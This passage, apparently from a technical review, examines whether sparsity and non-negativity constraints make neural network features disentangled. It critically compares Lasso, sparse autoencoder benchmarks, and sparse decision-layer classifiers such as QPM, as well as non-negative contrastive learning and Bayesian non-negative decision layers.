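Lachapelle and colleagues also applied independent component analysis (ICA) to the features trained with ridge. ICA searches for statistically independent combinations of features. Its scores fell sharply as the correlation between factors increased, whereas Lasso's hardly changed.

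How well Lasso separated the factors depended on the tasks. When the factors came in three fixed pairs and every task used exactly one pair, the scores remained reasonably high, even though no task used one member of a pair without the other. When every task used all six factors, Lasso performed poorly, and worse than ridge. But Lasso still separated the factors when every task used all six and gave most of them small weights, so exact zeros weren't necessary.

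### Correlated factors and missing combinations

Correlation between factors makes all of these scores harder to interpret. Suppose that fur and snow are each present in half of the images, and that 90% of the images have both or neither. A feature that equals fur then has 0.53 bits of information about snow, even though it doesn't respond to snow. The unmixed pair of features would get a MIG of only 0.47 and a MIR of 0.31. MCC can instead be too high. If one feature equals fur + snow and the other equals snow, and the two factors have equal variance, the MCC is 0.85 when the factors are uncorrelated but 0.99 when their correlation is 0.9. Lachapelle and colleagues' 0.96 is therefore more convincing as an improvement on ridge than as an absolute score. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) gives a similar warning about factors whose directions are alike, and compares methods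 only at the same setting.

Dorrell and colleagues avoid the first problem by measuring how much a feature reveals about each factor once all the other factors are known. In one experiment, a network received an image with a single lit pixel and had to output which of nine regions the pixel was in and which of nine positions it had within that region. The network had a ReLU and penalties on squared features and weights.

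When all combinations of region and position were equally common, each feature in the hidden layer responded to one or the other. Removing combinations from the corners of the nine-by-nine grid made the features increasingly mixed, but removing the diagonal didn't cause mixing. Correlating the two factors while keeping every combination caused less mixing than removing corners, even when the statistical dependence was equally strong. This agrees with the paper's theorem for linear autoencoders, where removing a single data point could switch the best solution from unmixed to mixed.

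Lachapelle and colleagues kept every combination of factors possible even at their highest correlation, so their experiment didn't test missing corners. Some corners are probably missing or extremely rare in photographs. Dorrell and colleagues found that a network allowed to trade accuracy for lower energy ignores very rare combinations, so those combinations no longer protect against mixing.

### Thousands of sparse factors

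The experiments described so far have a handful of factors and at least as many features. Recent tests of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) use far more factors than dimensions. An SAE is a network that learns to reconstruct another network's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry serves as a feature. The coefficients in the sum are usually non-negative, so most SAEs combine non-negativity with sparse activations.

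In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated activations from 16,384 factors in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Many factors form hierarchies, so that "golden retriever" can be active only if "dog" is, and factors under the same parent cannot be active together. Factors are also weakly correlated across the whole set. The researchers trained five types of SAE with 4,096 entries each and tested how well each entry detected the factor it matched best.

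They measured this by F1, which is 1 if an entry is active exactly when its factor is. The best type of SAE reached about 0.88. Linear classifiers trained on the true labels for the 4,096 most common factors averaged 0.974, so most of the information was available to a linear readout. The type of SAE with the most accurate reconstructions was poor at recovering factors. When the researchers strengthened the correlations between factors, reconstruction improved but F1 fell slightly, which they attribute to entries that combine correlated factors.

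Too much sparsity can cause such combinations. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), by the same two researchers, used five factors, with two active on average, and limited the SAE to 1.8 active entries. Entries then mixed in other factors in proportion to their correlation, but did not mix factors when they were uncorrelated.

However, SAEs can fail to recover even independent factors on a larger scale. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that three of four types of SAE explained 71% of the variation in synthetic activations with independent factors, but recovered only 7–9% of the factors. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found the true factors. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses synthetic data to check the benchmarks, because researchers can compute an SAE's true quality only on such data.

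### From synthetic data to photographs and text

The small experiments show that the constraints can cause separation, because removing them brings the mixing back. To expect the same in photographs, we would have to know that the factors occur in enough combinations or that the labels depend on different small sets of factors, and success on Shapes3D doesn't establish either.

Choosing a penalty's strength is also harder when the true factors are unknown. Lachapelle and colleagues point out that accuracy on new data can't be used to choose it, because mixed and unmixed features may predict equally well. They compared methods at the penalty strength with the highest MCC, a score that nobody can compute for ordinary photographs.

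Features can also appear mixed when the analysis leaves out a factor. Dorrell and colleagues trained a network to track three objects whose positions were correlated, and each feature responded to only one object. When they analysed the features as if there were only two objects, the features for the third appeared mixed. Annotated photographs could mislead in the same way, because the annotations always leave out some factors.

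The number of factors may matter most for text. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, note that disentanglement research usually assumes no more factors than dimensions, while dictionary methods such as SAEs assume more. Separating six factors with 188 features is weak evidence that a method would work when factors outnumber dimensions.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that failures on the benchmark are more likely than successes to carry over to real language models, since an SAE that fails when every factor is a straight direction is unlikely to work on a real model. That is reasonable if the benchmark is no harder than real activations in other ways. But they acknowledge that nobody knows how many factors a language model has or how strongly they are correlated, so some of their settings could be harder than a real model.

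## Classifiers with sparse decision layers

Researchers who build sparse classifiers for photographs and text have no list of the true factors, so they measure other properties, such as how many features each class uses and how each feature's activity spreads over classes and image regions. Wong and colleagues refit only the last layer of a trained network. Later methods also retrain the features to suit the sparse layer, which could separate mixed features.

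### Refitting the last layer

Wong and colleagues run the training data through a finished network and record the features. They rescale each feature to mean zero and variance one, so that the penalty on a weight doesn't depend on the feature's units. They then fit new weights and biases by minimizing

$$L(W,b) + \lambda \sum_{c,i}\Big(\alpha\,|w_{ci}| + \tfrac{1-\alpha}{2}\,w_{ci}^2\Big).$$

Here $L$ is the average prediction error, which for a classifier is the cross-entropy. The penalty, known as the elastic net, combines the Lasso (absolute-value) and ridge (squared) penalties in proportions set by $\alpha$, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The Lasso penalty pulls a weight toward zero equally hard however small the weight is, so it makes many weights exactly zero. The ridge penalty's pull weakens as the weight shrinks, so it rarely makes a weight zero, but it encourages strongly correlated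 features to enter the layer together.

The absolute-value penalty also limits the softmax shift, because the sum of a feature's absolute weights is lowest when its median weight is zero. Weights can still be positive or negative, so contributions can still cancel.

Wong and colleagues compute a regularization path rather than fixing $\lambda$ in advance. They start with the smallest $\lambda$ that makes every weight zero, then lower it over 100 values to a thousandth of its starting value, initializing each fit with the previous solution. From the resulting layers, which range from empty to dense, they choose the sparsest one whose accuracy on held-out validation data is within 5% of the best.

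Existing software was too slow for fitting sparse decision layers. On the features of 50,000 small photographs, a standard solver took almost 13 hours, while the team's solver, glm-saga, took 33 minutes. It computed the full regularization path for ImageNet in about six hours. An accurate ImageNet layer needed only 20 to 30 features per class instead of 2,048, and toxic-comment classifiers needed fewer than ten.

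### Keeping only the top features

A reader could get a short explanation from the dense layer by looking only at its largest weights. To test this shortcut, Wong and colleagues restricted each layer to the features with the largest weights (ten for images, five for text), and separately to all the others. The table gives accuracy in percent for ImageNet, Places-10 (photographs of ten kinds of scene), SST (sentences with positive or negative sentiment) and insulting comments.

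| Task | Dense: all | Dense: top | Dense: others | Sparse: all | Sparse: top | Sparse: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.03 | 58.46 | 55.22 | 72.24 | 69.78 | 10.84 |
| Places-10 | 83.30 | 83.60 | 81.20 | 77.40 | 77.40 | 10.00 |
| SST | 91.51 | 53.10 | 91.28 | 90.37 | 90.37 | 50.92 |
| Insults | 72.72 | 50.00 | 50.00 | 77.14 | 75.80 | 50.00 |

On SST, the dense layer's top five features alone give accuracy only slightly above chance, and removing them barely lowers accuracy, so a list of those five would be a poor summary of the model. The sparse layer's top five alone match its full accuracy, and removing them lowers accuracy to near chance.

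Places-10 is an exception. The dense layer's top ten features are enough for full accuracy, but so are the remaining features together. The evidence is redundant, so the top ten are only one of several sufficient sets. A variant of the Places-10 network trained to resist small malicious changes to its input showed the same redundancy, with 76.1% accuracy from the top ten features and 76.4% from the others.

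The insult results suggest that the test understates how much the top features matter. Half of the comments in that test set are insults, so a classifier that gives every comment the same label scores exactly 50%. The dense layer scores exactly 50.00% with only its top five features, and the same with only the others, but 72.72% with both. Removing many contributions probably pushes every score to the same side of the threshold. Adjusting the bias afterwards might recover some accuracy. The test measures how well part of a layer reproduces the whole, which is what a reader of explanations needs to know, but it doesn't measure how much information the top features contain.

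### A bias in a toxicity classifier

Sparsity also helped Wong and colleagues find a fault in two language models that label comments as toxic, Toxic-BERT and Debiased-BERT. Other researchers had already found that Toxic-BERT treated mentions of identity groups as evidence of toxicity, and had trained Debiased-BERT to correct this. They had needed comments labeled for identity and demographic groups to find the original bias.

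Wong and colleagues fitted a sparse layer to each model and used LIME to list the words that most activated each feature. In the sparse Toxic-BERT, words for nationalities, religions and sexual identities made up 27% of the words displayed for features that indicate toxicity. In the sparse Debiased-BERT, these words no longer counted towards toxicity but made up 43% of the words displayed for features that indicate its absence. Debiasing seemed to have reversed the bias instead of removing it.

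To check this, the researchers added the word "christianity" to the end of toxic comments that the sparse Debiased-BERT had labelled correctly. The label changed to non-toxic in 74.4% of cases. With the original dense layer, 62.2% of the same comments were labelled non-toxic. The original model was therefore biased too, although its highest-weighted features had not made this obvious. In the three examples the researchers print, the toxicity score was only 0.51 or 0.52 before the change and the threshold is 0.5, so a flipped label can reflect a small shift.

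### Selecting features without changing them

Refitting the decision layer doesn't change the features, so a mixed feature stays mixed. Sparsity might still lead the layer to use the less mixed features, since the theory of Lachapelle and colleagues suggests that unmixed features need fewer weights when a task depends on few factors. Wong and colleagues report that features that enter the path early look more closely related to the class. This doesn't show that those features are less mixed, because a husky detector that combines fur, ears and snow is also closely related to its class.

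Annotators predicted the sparse model's choices better than the dense model's, which is evidence that a different selection of features gave people a better summary. The result can't be evidence of unmixing, because the features themselves didn't change.

Frozen features also limit how sparse the layer can be. *Take 5* (Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn, 2023) reports that a layer with at most five features per class reached only 58.0% accuracy on ImageNet. They keep the sparse layer fixed and retrain the features to suit it, the reverse of what Wong and colleagues do.

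### Five features out of fifty

Their classifier, the SLDD-Model (for "sparse low-dimensional decision"), has 50 features in total and uses an average of five per class. They chose five because the psychologist George Miller estimated in 1956 that people can handle about seven items at once, plus or minus two. They build the model in four steps:

1. Train an ordinary network with an additional loss that encourages features to respond to different places in an image.
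2. Select 50 features with a version of glm-saga that penalizes all of a feature's weights together. Each run adds the strongest feature not yet selected.
3. Fit a sparse layer to those 50 features and take a solution with an average of five non-zero weights per class.
4. Fix this layer and continue to train the rest of the network.

For the additional loss, let $f_i(x,y)$ be the activation of feature $i$ at an image position, and let $\hat c$ be the predicted class. Then

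$$m_i(x,y) = \frac{e^{f_i(x,y)}}{\sum_{x',y'} e^{f_i(x',y')}} \cdot \frac{z_i}{\max_j z_j} \cdot \frac{|w_{\hat c i}|}{\|w_{\hat c}\|_2}, \qquad L_{\text{div}} = -\sum_{x,y} \max_i m_i(x,y).$$

The first fraction turns each map into shares that add up to one, and the other two give more influence to active features with large weights. Where maps overlap, only the largest value counts, so the loss is lowest when the maps don't overlap.

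This makes features differ in location but does not ensure that each feature represents only one factor. A feature could respond to the beak of one species and the tail of another without penalty, as long as no other feature responded to the same place in either photograph. A single map could also cover both a dog's coat and the snow beside it.

On CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, retraining raised the accuracy of the 50-feature model from 81.7% to 84.0%, compared with 86.6% for the dense network. Accuracy also rose on photographs of cars and aircraft, and on NABirds, a larger bird collection. On ImageNet, the retrained model reached 72.8%. The features adapted to the layer, but we can't tell from accuracy alone whether they became less mixed.

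### Equal weights

If a feature has a large weight for one species and small weights for others, training can lower the loss by turning it into a detector for that species. In *Q-SENN*, Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023) try to prevent this by allowing only three weights, $-\alpha$, $0$ and $\alpha$. A stronger activation then raises the score of every class with weight $\alpha$ by the same amount.

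They select 50 features as before and fit a layer with glm-saga under the weakest penalty on the path. They keep the largest weights, five per class on average, and replace each with plus or minus their average magnitude. They then retrain the features with this layer fixed, compute a new layer, and repeat the cycle several times. They expect the repetition to remove assignments that are based on accidental correlations, because a feature that has to be used for many classes becomes more general.

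The strongest evidence for this is from TravelingBirds, a version of CUB with artificial backgrounds that correlate with the species in the training photographs but not in the test photographs. A dense ResNet-50 scored 39.4%, and fitting a sparse layer to its ordinary frozen features lowered this to 36.0%. The SLDD-Model scored 64.1% and Q-SENN 67.3%. Refitting the last layer didn't remove the dependence on the background, but the methods that retrain features reduced it greatly. Those methods also use the diversity loss and only 50 features, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sparse weights. They might also be less effective against a background that many classes share, as snow might be, than against one tied to a single species.

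Norrenbrock and colleagues also measure how well the features match the bird attributes that people labeled in CUB. The score was 1.0 for ordinary features, 1.9 for SLDD, 2.2 for Q-SENN, and 3.0 for a network trained directly on the attribute labels. This is modest evidence that retraining makes features more like single attributes.

Their other measure, Dependence, is meant to distinguish general concepts from class detectors, and lower scores are better. On CUB it was 46.9% for SLDD and 30.0% for Q-SENN. It was 10.4% for the dense network and 49.2% for a sparse layer fitted to a conventionally trained network without changing its features. Since Dependence can change this much when only the decision layer changes, Q-SENN's lower score may be due to its equal weights and doesn't show that its features are more general.

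### Choosing the assignments by optimization

The Quadratic Programming Enhanced Model (QPM) simplifies the layer further. Every class has exactly five features, each with weight 1, and the layer has no negative weights and no biases. If $S_c$ is the set of features assigned to class $c$, the logit is $s_c = \sum_{i \in S_c} z_i$. The weights are therefore both sparse and non-negative.

Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), in *QPM*, select the features and assign them to classes in a single optimization. Let $u_i$ be 1 if the model keeps feature $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $W_{ci}$ be 1 if class $c$ uses it. They maximize

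$$\sum_{c,i} a_{ci}\,W_{ci}\,u_i \;-\; \sum_{i,j} r_{ij}\,u_i u_j \;+\; \sum_i \ell_i\,u_i ,$$

where $a_{ci}$ is the correlation between feature $i$ and membership of class $c$, $r_{ij}$ measures how similar two features' correlations with the classes are, and $\ell_i$ is higher for features that respond to a small part of the image. The solution must keep exactly 50 features, give each class five of them, and give no two classes the same five.

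The researchers first solve an easier version of the problem, then add constraints for the classes that violate them. This usually took less than four hours for the bird and car datasets and about 11 hours for ImageNet. They then hold the assignment fixed and retrain the features. The table gives their accuracy figures in percent for a ResNet-50, with the bird photographs cropped to the bird.

| Decision layer | Features retrained for it | Features per class | CUB | Cars | ImageNet |
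|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | No | 2,048 | 86.6 | 92.1 | 76.1 |
| Sparse, fitted with glm-saga | No | 5 | 78.0 | 86.8 | 58.0 |
| SLDD | Yes | 5 | 84.5 | 91.1 | 72.7 |
| Q-SENN | Yes | 5 | 84.7 | 91.5 | 74.3 |
| QPM | Yes | 5 | 85.1 | 91.8 | 74.2 |

Two classes are easy to compare because every class has five equally weighted features. In one QPM, Rottweiler and Doberman share four features and differ only in one that responds to the head. As expected from this assignment, the model mistook a Doberman for a Rottweiler in a photograph that didn't show the head.

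### General concepts or collections of classes

With 200 classes, 50 features and five features per class, each feature serves 20 classes on average. On ImageNet, the average is 100. This sharing discourages features that detect only one class. PIP-Net, an earlier method with sparse weights but hundreds of features, has some features with 99% of their activation on one class.

A shared feature could still be a detector for an arbitrary collection of classes. Suppose that each QPM feature equals 1 if the image belongs to any of its assigned classes and 0 otherwise. For an image of class $c$, the logits are then

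$$s_c = 5, \qquad s_{c'} = |S_c \cap S_{c'}| \le 4 \quad \text{for every other class } c',$$

because no two classes have the same five features. The correct class always wins, and multiplying the features by a large number brings the cross-entropy as close to zero as we like. A feature assigned to gulls and sparrows could respond to white wings in one and striped backs in the other. Neither the sparse non-negative weights nor the loss rules this out.

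*MonoQPM* (Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) considers the same possibility and argues that a few simple concepts shared by several classes are easier to learn than a detector for every class. This is plausible when the classes assigned to a feature are similar, which the correlations in the optimization encourage. A feature may still need several concepts to cover 20 or 100 classes.

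The measures in *QPM* can't settle which kind of feature the model learns. Class-Independence is

$$\tau = 1 - \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} \max_c \frac{\sum_{x \in c}\big(z_i(x) - \min z_i\big)}{\sum_{x}\big(z_i(x) - \min z_i\big)},$$

where $D$ is the number of features and $x$ runs over the training images. For each feature, it takes the share of activation that falls on the class with the most, then subtracts the average share from one. A collection detector for 20 classes of equal size puts one twentieth of its activation on each, so it scores 95%. With 100 classes it scores 99%. QPM scored 97.0% on CUB and 99.1% on ImageNet. These scores rule out single-class detectors in most cases, but are about what one would expect from arbitrary collections. The dense network scored even higher, at 98.0% and 99.4%.

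Contrastiveness measures how clearly a feature is either on or off, based on how little two bell curves fitted to its values overlap. On CUB, it was 74.4% for the dense network and 96.0% for QPM. A collection detector would score close to 100%, since it is always fully on or fully off.

Structural Grounding measures whether bird species that people describe as similar also have similar weights in the decision layer. QPM scored 47.9%, the dense network 34.0%, and the sparse layer on frozen features 2.5%. The sparse layer scored low because it gives similar birds almost entirely different features. The measure can't detect whether QPM's retraining unmixes the features, because QPM fixes its weights before retraining.

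SID@5, which measures whether a class's five features respond to different places, rose from 57.7% for the dense network to 90.1% for QPM. The metric has the same limitation as the diversity loss. Norrenbrock and colleagues acknowledge that neurons with several meanings probably remain in QPM and are hard to measure.

### An adapter for a frozen network

In *DINO-QPM*, Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn (2026) apply QPM to DINOv2, a large vision network trained without labels. They keep DINOv2 frozen and train a small network, the adapter, on top of it. The adapter turns DINOv2's description of each image patch into new features, which the model averages over the image. The researchers then select 50 features, assign five to each class with QPM's optimization, and retrain only the adapter.

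DINO-QPM also penalizes the absolute values of the features and their maps, which encourages sparse activations as well as sparse weights. It reached 88.3% accuracy on CUB without cropping and 94.0% on cars, compared with 87.9% and 91.7% for an ordinary linear layer on DINOv2's summary of the whole image. Accuracy was the same with only 40 features and four per class.

DINO-QPM keeps DINOv2 frozen, so its adapter does what retraining does in the other models. Adding layers to the adapter hardly affected the dense model but greatly improved the sparse one. This fits the idea that a sparse layer needs features in a suitable form, even when the frozen network already contains the information. On CUB, a stronger penalty on the maps also raised accuracy, so the accuracy isn't due to the sparse weights alone.

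Zimmermann and colleagues introduced Plausibility to judge the features. It measures the share of the prediction's heatmap that falls on the bird or within a small margin around its outline. DINO-QPM scored 95.0%, a ResNet-50 QPM 82.9%, and the linear layer on DINOv2 42.6%, so DINO-QPM's heatmaps contain much less background. But a feature that responds to beaks in some species and tails in others would also get a perfect score.

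Plausibility can be high even for maps that play no part in the decision. One variant classified images from DINOv2's summary of the whole image and applied the same adapter to the patches only to draw the maps. It scored 99.2% on plausibility. In DINO-QPM itself, the maps do feed the decision, since each feature is the average of its map.

DINO-QPM's features scored 100.0% for contrastiveness on both datasets. Their Class-Independence on CUB was 93.7%, lower than the ResNet-50 QPM's 96.8%. As with QPM, features that detect collections of species could produce these scores.

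### Splitting the retrained features

In MonoQPM, Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues test for mixing more directly by trying to split each feature of a finished QPM into separate concepts. For each correctly classified training image from the feature's assigned classes, they record how much of each channel in the earlier layers is active. They reduce each image's record to one number, using the class labels to find the direction that best separates the classes. They then fit different numbers of bell-shaped clusters to these values and choose the number with a statistical criterion that penalizes additional clusters. Each cluster counts as a concept, and a class can belong to more than one.

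On CUB, this gave an average of 2.58 concepts per feature. One feature split into a concept for white seabirds and another for sparrows, with the parakeet auklet in both. The average was 2.38 for cars and 4.93 for ImageNet, where each feature is shared by many more classes. On four smaller datasets, the average stayed above two for every combination of feature count and features per class that the researchers tried.

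The clearest evidence of mixing comes from CUBCars, which combines the 200 bird species with 196 types of car. Birds and cars share few visual concepts apart from colour, and cars of the same type usually vary in colour. Yet QPM assigned many features to both birds and cars. For a ResNet-50, on average, 62% of the class pairs that shared a feature came from the same dataset, compared with about 50% of random pairs. After the split, the share rose to 100%, as it did for two other convolutional networks.

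QPM's selection step may cause this mixing because it fixes the sparse layer before retraining. Once the optimization has assigned a feature to both a gull and a pickup truck, retraining can't remove either assignment. It lowers the loss most by making the feature respond to both, unless the feature can detect something they share.

Norrenbrock and colleagues say that QPM has polysemantic features, their term for mixed ones, but no superposition in its final layer. They use "superposition" only for computation along overlapping directions that don't align with single neurons. Under Elhage and colleagues' definition, storing about 129 concepts in 50 features would be superposition.

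To test whether the split is useful, they change how the model computes its logits. For each feature, they find the assigned class with the highest logit and keep the activation only for concepts that include that class. For the other concepts, they set it to the value the feature has when it detects no evidence. The top prediction stays the same by design, but classes that share a feature only through another concept get lower scores.

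They measure the benefit with conformal prediction, which returns a set of classes guaranteed to contain the correct one at a chosen rate. At the same rate, smaller sets are more useful. *CHiQPM* (2025) had already built such sets into a QPM.

On ImageNet, MonoQPM's sets were 66% as large as the original QPM's at a rate of 88%. These sets were of a type that is sensitive to small scores on unlikely classes.

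Smaller sets don't prove that the original features were mixed, however. Suppose a feature responds only to red and contributes to the scores of both red birds and red cars. Splitting it into a red-bird feature and a red-car feature would lower the car scores on images of birds, which would shrink the sets even though the original feature had only one meaning. The clustering could well produce such a split, since it uses activity from the whole image, not just the part that triggers the feature.

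Results from a simpler method support this doubt. The method divides each feature's classes into groups with similar weights in the original dense network, without examining what activates the feature. On CUB, with an average of two groups per feature, it lowered the researchers' main score for oversized sets from 2.75 to 2.00, while MonoQPM lowered it to 1.97. Most of the gain may therefore come from knowing which classes resemble each other. MonoQPM did better on a second type of set, though, and unlike the simpler method, it didn't make the predicted probabilities worse on CUB.

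The results were weaker for a Swin Transformer, which doesn't use ReLUs. One type of set became smaller, but the other became slightly larger and the predicted probabilities got worse.

Splitting features also means that fewer classes use each one, which could turn them back into class detectors. On CUB, MonoQPM has about 129 concepts, and each of the 200 species uses five features, so about eight species use each concept on average, or more if species belong to several concepts of the same feature. On ImageNet, about 20 classes use each concept. The concepts are more specific than QPM's features, but most are still far from detecting a single class.

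## Classifiers with non-negative features or weights

QPM's weights are non-negative because its optimization assigns only ones and zeros. Other researchers impose non-negativity directly, usually by passing the features, the weights or both through a ReLU, and let training determine the values.

### A ReLU in contrastive training

Wang and colleagues tested their theory on SimCLR, a standard method of contrastive learning. In SimCLR, a backbone network computes features of an image, and a smaller network, the projector, turns them into the vector $f(x)$ that enters the loss. If $x^+$ is another altered copy of the same photograph and $x_1^-, \dots, x_M^-$ come from other photographs, the loss is

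$$-\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \frac{e^{f(x)^\top f(x^+)}}{e^{f(x)^\top f(x^+)} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{f(x)^\top f(x_i^-)}} .$$

Non-negative contrastive learning (NCL) differs from ordinary contrastive learning only in replacing $f(x)$ with $\operatorname{ReLU}(f(x))$. Two non-negative vectors are perpendicular only if they share no active feature, so to keep the vectors of different photographs apart, the network has to set most features to zero for each photograph.

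A ReLU can also turn a feature off permanently. If the projector's output for a feature is negative on every image, the ReLU's output and gradient are both zero, so training can't reactivate the feature. In one example from Wang and colleagues, 86 of 512 features were dead in this way. Their remedy keeps the ReLU's output but computes the gradient as if the function were a GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU that has a gradient for negative inputs. This helped on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but the plain ReLU worked better on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

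With NCL, about 90% of the features were zero for a typical image, while ordinary contrastive learning produced no zeros. Wang and colleagues also compared NCL with a penalty on the absolute values of the features, using the squared loss from their theory. On CIFAR-10, 69.65% of the NCL features were zero, compared with 0.03% of the penalized ones. This comparison puts the penalty at a disadvantage, because only magnitudes below 0.00001 counted as zero, and gradient descent tends to leave penalized features close to zero but not exactly zero unless they are clipped.

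NCL also concentrates useful information in fewer features. On ImageNet-100, a linear classifier reached 68.9% accuracy both with all 2,048 projector features and with only the 512 that had the highest average activation, but 64.3% with 512 random features. For ordinary contrastive learning, the three figures were 66.8%, 66.5% and 66.2%, so it made little difference which quarter of the features was used.

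For their main accuracy tests, Wang and colleagues discarded the projector, as is usual, and classified from the backbone's features. In these tests, NCL improved accuracy by an average of 0.6 points with a frozen backbone and 0.9 points after fine-tuning. But the ReLU constrains only the projector's output, so a decision layer built on the backbone's features would not receive the sparse features that make NCL attractive for explanations.

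### What the scores reward

To check whether the features had become more meaningful, Wang and colleagues used a score called class consistency. For feature $i$, it is the share of the images activating the feature that belong to their most frequent class:

$$\max_c \frac{|\{x \in c : z_i(x) > 0\}|}{|\{x : z_i(x) > 0\}|} .$$

NCL clearly raised the class-consistency score, the share of the images activating a feature that come from its most common class, on the datasets tested. The images that most activated a feature also came mostly from one class. However, the score is highest for class detectors, even those that mix several properties. A husky detector that combines fur, ears and snow scores 100%, while a feature that responds only to fur, and equally often to the cats, dogs, deer and horses of CIFAR-10, scores 25%. Sparsity alone also raises the score, because a feature that is positive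 for every image scores 10% on CIFAR-10 even if its values rank the images sensibly.

One of their experiments suggests that NCL does learn class detectors when the training pairs allow it. They drew both images in each training pair from the same CIFAR-10 class, so the ten labels correspond to the latent classes in the theory. The network's activity then fell mostly on ten features, consistent with the theorem on latent classes.

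Their other score, SEPIN@k, uses neither class labels nor known factors. Kien Do and Truyen Tran proposed it to measure how much information about the input $x$ a feature carries beyond all the other features:

$$\text{SEPIN@}k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} I\big(x;\, z_{r_i} \,\big|\, z_{\neq r_i}\big),$$

where $z_{\neq r_i}$ stands for all features except $z_{r_i}$, and $r_1, r_2, \dots$ lists the features from the highest value of this information to the lowest. SEPIN@1 thus describes a single feature, and SEPIN@all is the average over all of them.

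It is easy to calculate for the four pairs of features used earlier to compare MIG and MIR, when fur and snow each appear in half of the images. The values are in bits.

| $z_1$; $z_2$ | SEPIN@1 | SEPIN@2 |
|---|---|---|
| fur; snow | 1 | 1 |
| fur + snow; snow | 1 | 0.75 |
| fur; fur | 0 | 0 |
| fur + 2 × snow; always 0 | 2 | 1 |

SEPIN@1 is the same for the unmixed pair and the mixed pair in the second row. It is highest in the last row, where one feature encodes both factors and the other does nothing. SEPIN penalizes redundancy, which often accompanies mixing but isn't the same thing. It also doesn't measure whether the information a feature carries would be meaningful to a person.

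Wang and colleagues estimate the score by taking a lower bound on the information in all the features and subtracting a lower bound on the information in all but one. Both bounds are derived from the contrastive loss, and their difference isn't necessarily a lower bound on the true score. The bounds also use the features' own dot products, so the estimate is roughly how much worse the contrastive loss gets when they delete a feature. (Their appendix equates information with the loss itself, which has the wrong sign and is presumably a mistake.) Deleting a feature with large values changes the dot products more, so the result can depend on how a network scales its features as well as what they encode.

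On ImageNet-100, with values multiplied by 100, NCL raised SEPIN@1 from 0.88 to 7.43 and SEPIN@100 from 0.69 to 3.87. SEPIN@all barely changed, from 0.47 to 0.48. If SEPIN@all is an average over all 2,048 features, the average for those outside the top 100 must have fallen from about 0.46 to 0.31. So NCL concentrated distinct information in its leading features with little change in the total, which fits the result for the best 512 features.

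Wang and colleagues also ran one test with known factors, on dSprites, a dataset of simple computer-generated shapes. NCL raised MIG, their only score that compares features with true factors, from 0.037 to 0.065, which is still close to zero on a scale that goes up to 1. They suggest that the standard ways of altering photographs may not suit these images well.

### Non-negative cross-entropy

Cross-entropy has the same form as the contrastive loss if we treat an image's features $z$ and its class's weights $w_c$ as a pair. Wang and colleagues therefore pass both vectors through a ReLU and call the result non-negative cross-entropy. They trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet-100 with each loss, starting from random weights and from a network pretrained with SimCLR. The table gives accuracy in percent.

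| Loss | From random weights | From pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 76.1 | 78.6 |
| Non-negative cross-entropy | 78.6 | 80.2 |
| Cross-entropy, with projector | 78.4 | 81.1 |
| Non-negative cross-entropy, with projector | 79.2 | 82.0 |

Training from random weights without a projector was also about twice as fast before the 40th pass through the data.

A ResNet-18's features are already non-negative, and the softmax shift can make any weights non-negative too. The 2.5-point gain in the first column therefore probably comes from the ReLU on the weights changing the path that training takes. A projector's output can be negative, so the constraint does restrict its features, but the gains with a projector were smaller, at 0.8 and 0.9 points. Adding the projector to ordinary cross-entropy helped almost as much as non-negativity did.

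Wang and colleagues report only accuracy and speed for these classifiers, so their experiment provides no evidence that supervised features separate. Hu and colleagues measured separation in a similar network while testing their own method.

### How BNDL works

In the Bayesian Non-negative Decision Layer (BNDL), let $\theta_j$ hold the uncertain features of image $j$ and $\Phi$ the uncertain weights. The model assumes that

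$$\theta_j \sim \text{Gamma}(1,1), \qquad \Phi \sim \text{Gamma}(1,1), \qquad y_j \sim \text{Category}(\theta_j \Phi),$$

where $y_j$ is the label. In another version, the network sets the first parameter of the features' prior for each image.

After seeing the labels, one would like to know which features and weights are now plausible, but this posterior distribution has no usable formula. Hu and colleagues approximate it with Weibull distributions, which resemble gamma distributions but are easier to train. To sample from a Weibull distribution with shape $k$ and scale $\lambda$, one draws $\varepsilon$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes

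$$\lambda\,\big(-\ln(1-\varepsilon)\big)^{1/k} .$$

Because this is a smooth function of $k$ and $\lambda$, gradient descent can adjust both. For the features, they come from two small networks, $f_k$ and $f_\lambda$, applied to the backbone's output $h_j$:

$$k_j = \operatorname{Softplus}\big(f_k(h_j)\big), \qquad \lambda_j = \frac{\operatorname{ReLU}\big(f_\lambda(h_j)\big)}{\Gamma(1 + 1/k_j)} .$$

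Softplus is a smooth function that is always positive. The denominator makes the mean of the distribution equal to $\operatorname{ReLU}(f_\lambda(h_j))$. The paper prints an exponential in place of the gamma function $\Gamma$, but an exponential wouldn't give the stated mean. The weights have Weibull distributions of the same form, with trainable matrices in place of $f_k$ and $f_\lambda$.

Training maximizes

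$$\sum_j \mathbb{E}_q\big[\ln p(y_j \mid \theta_j, \Phi)\big] \;-\; \sum_j \text{KL}\big(q(\theta_j)\,\|\,p(\theta_j)\big) \;-\; \text{KL}\big(q(\Phi)\,\|\,p(\Phi)\big),$$

where $q$ is the Weibull approximation and $p$ the model. The first sum rewards correct labels, averaged over random features and weights. The KL terms (for Kullback–Leibler divergence) measure how far the approximation has moved from the priors.

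As $k$ grows, each Weibull distribution narrows to a single value, and Hu and colleagues treat BNDL in this limit as plain NMF. But the entries of $\theta_j\Phi$ needn't sum to one, as probabilities must, and the paper doesn't specify how the model normalizes them. It calls them "logits" when describing the uncertainty test, which suggests a softmax. If so, requiring the weights to be non-negative doesn't by itself rule out any classifier.

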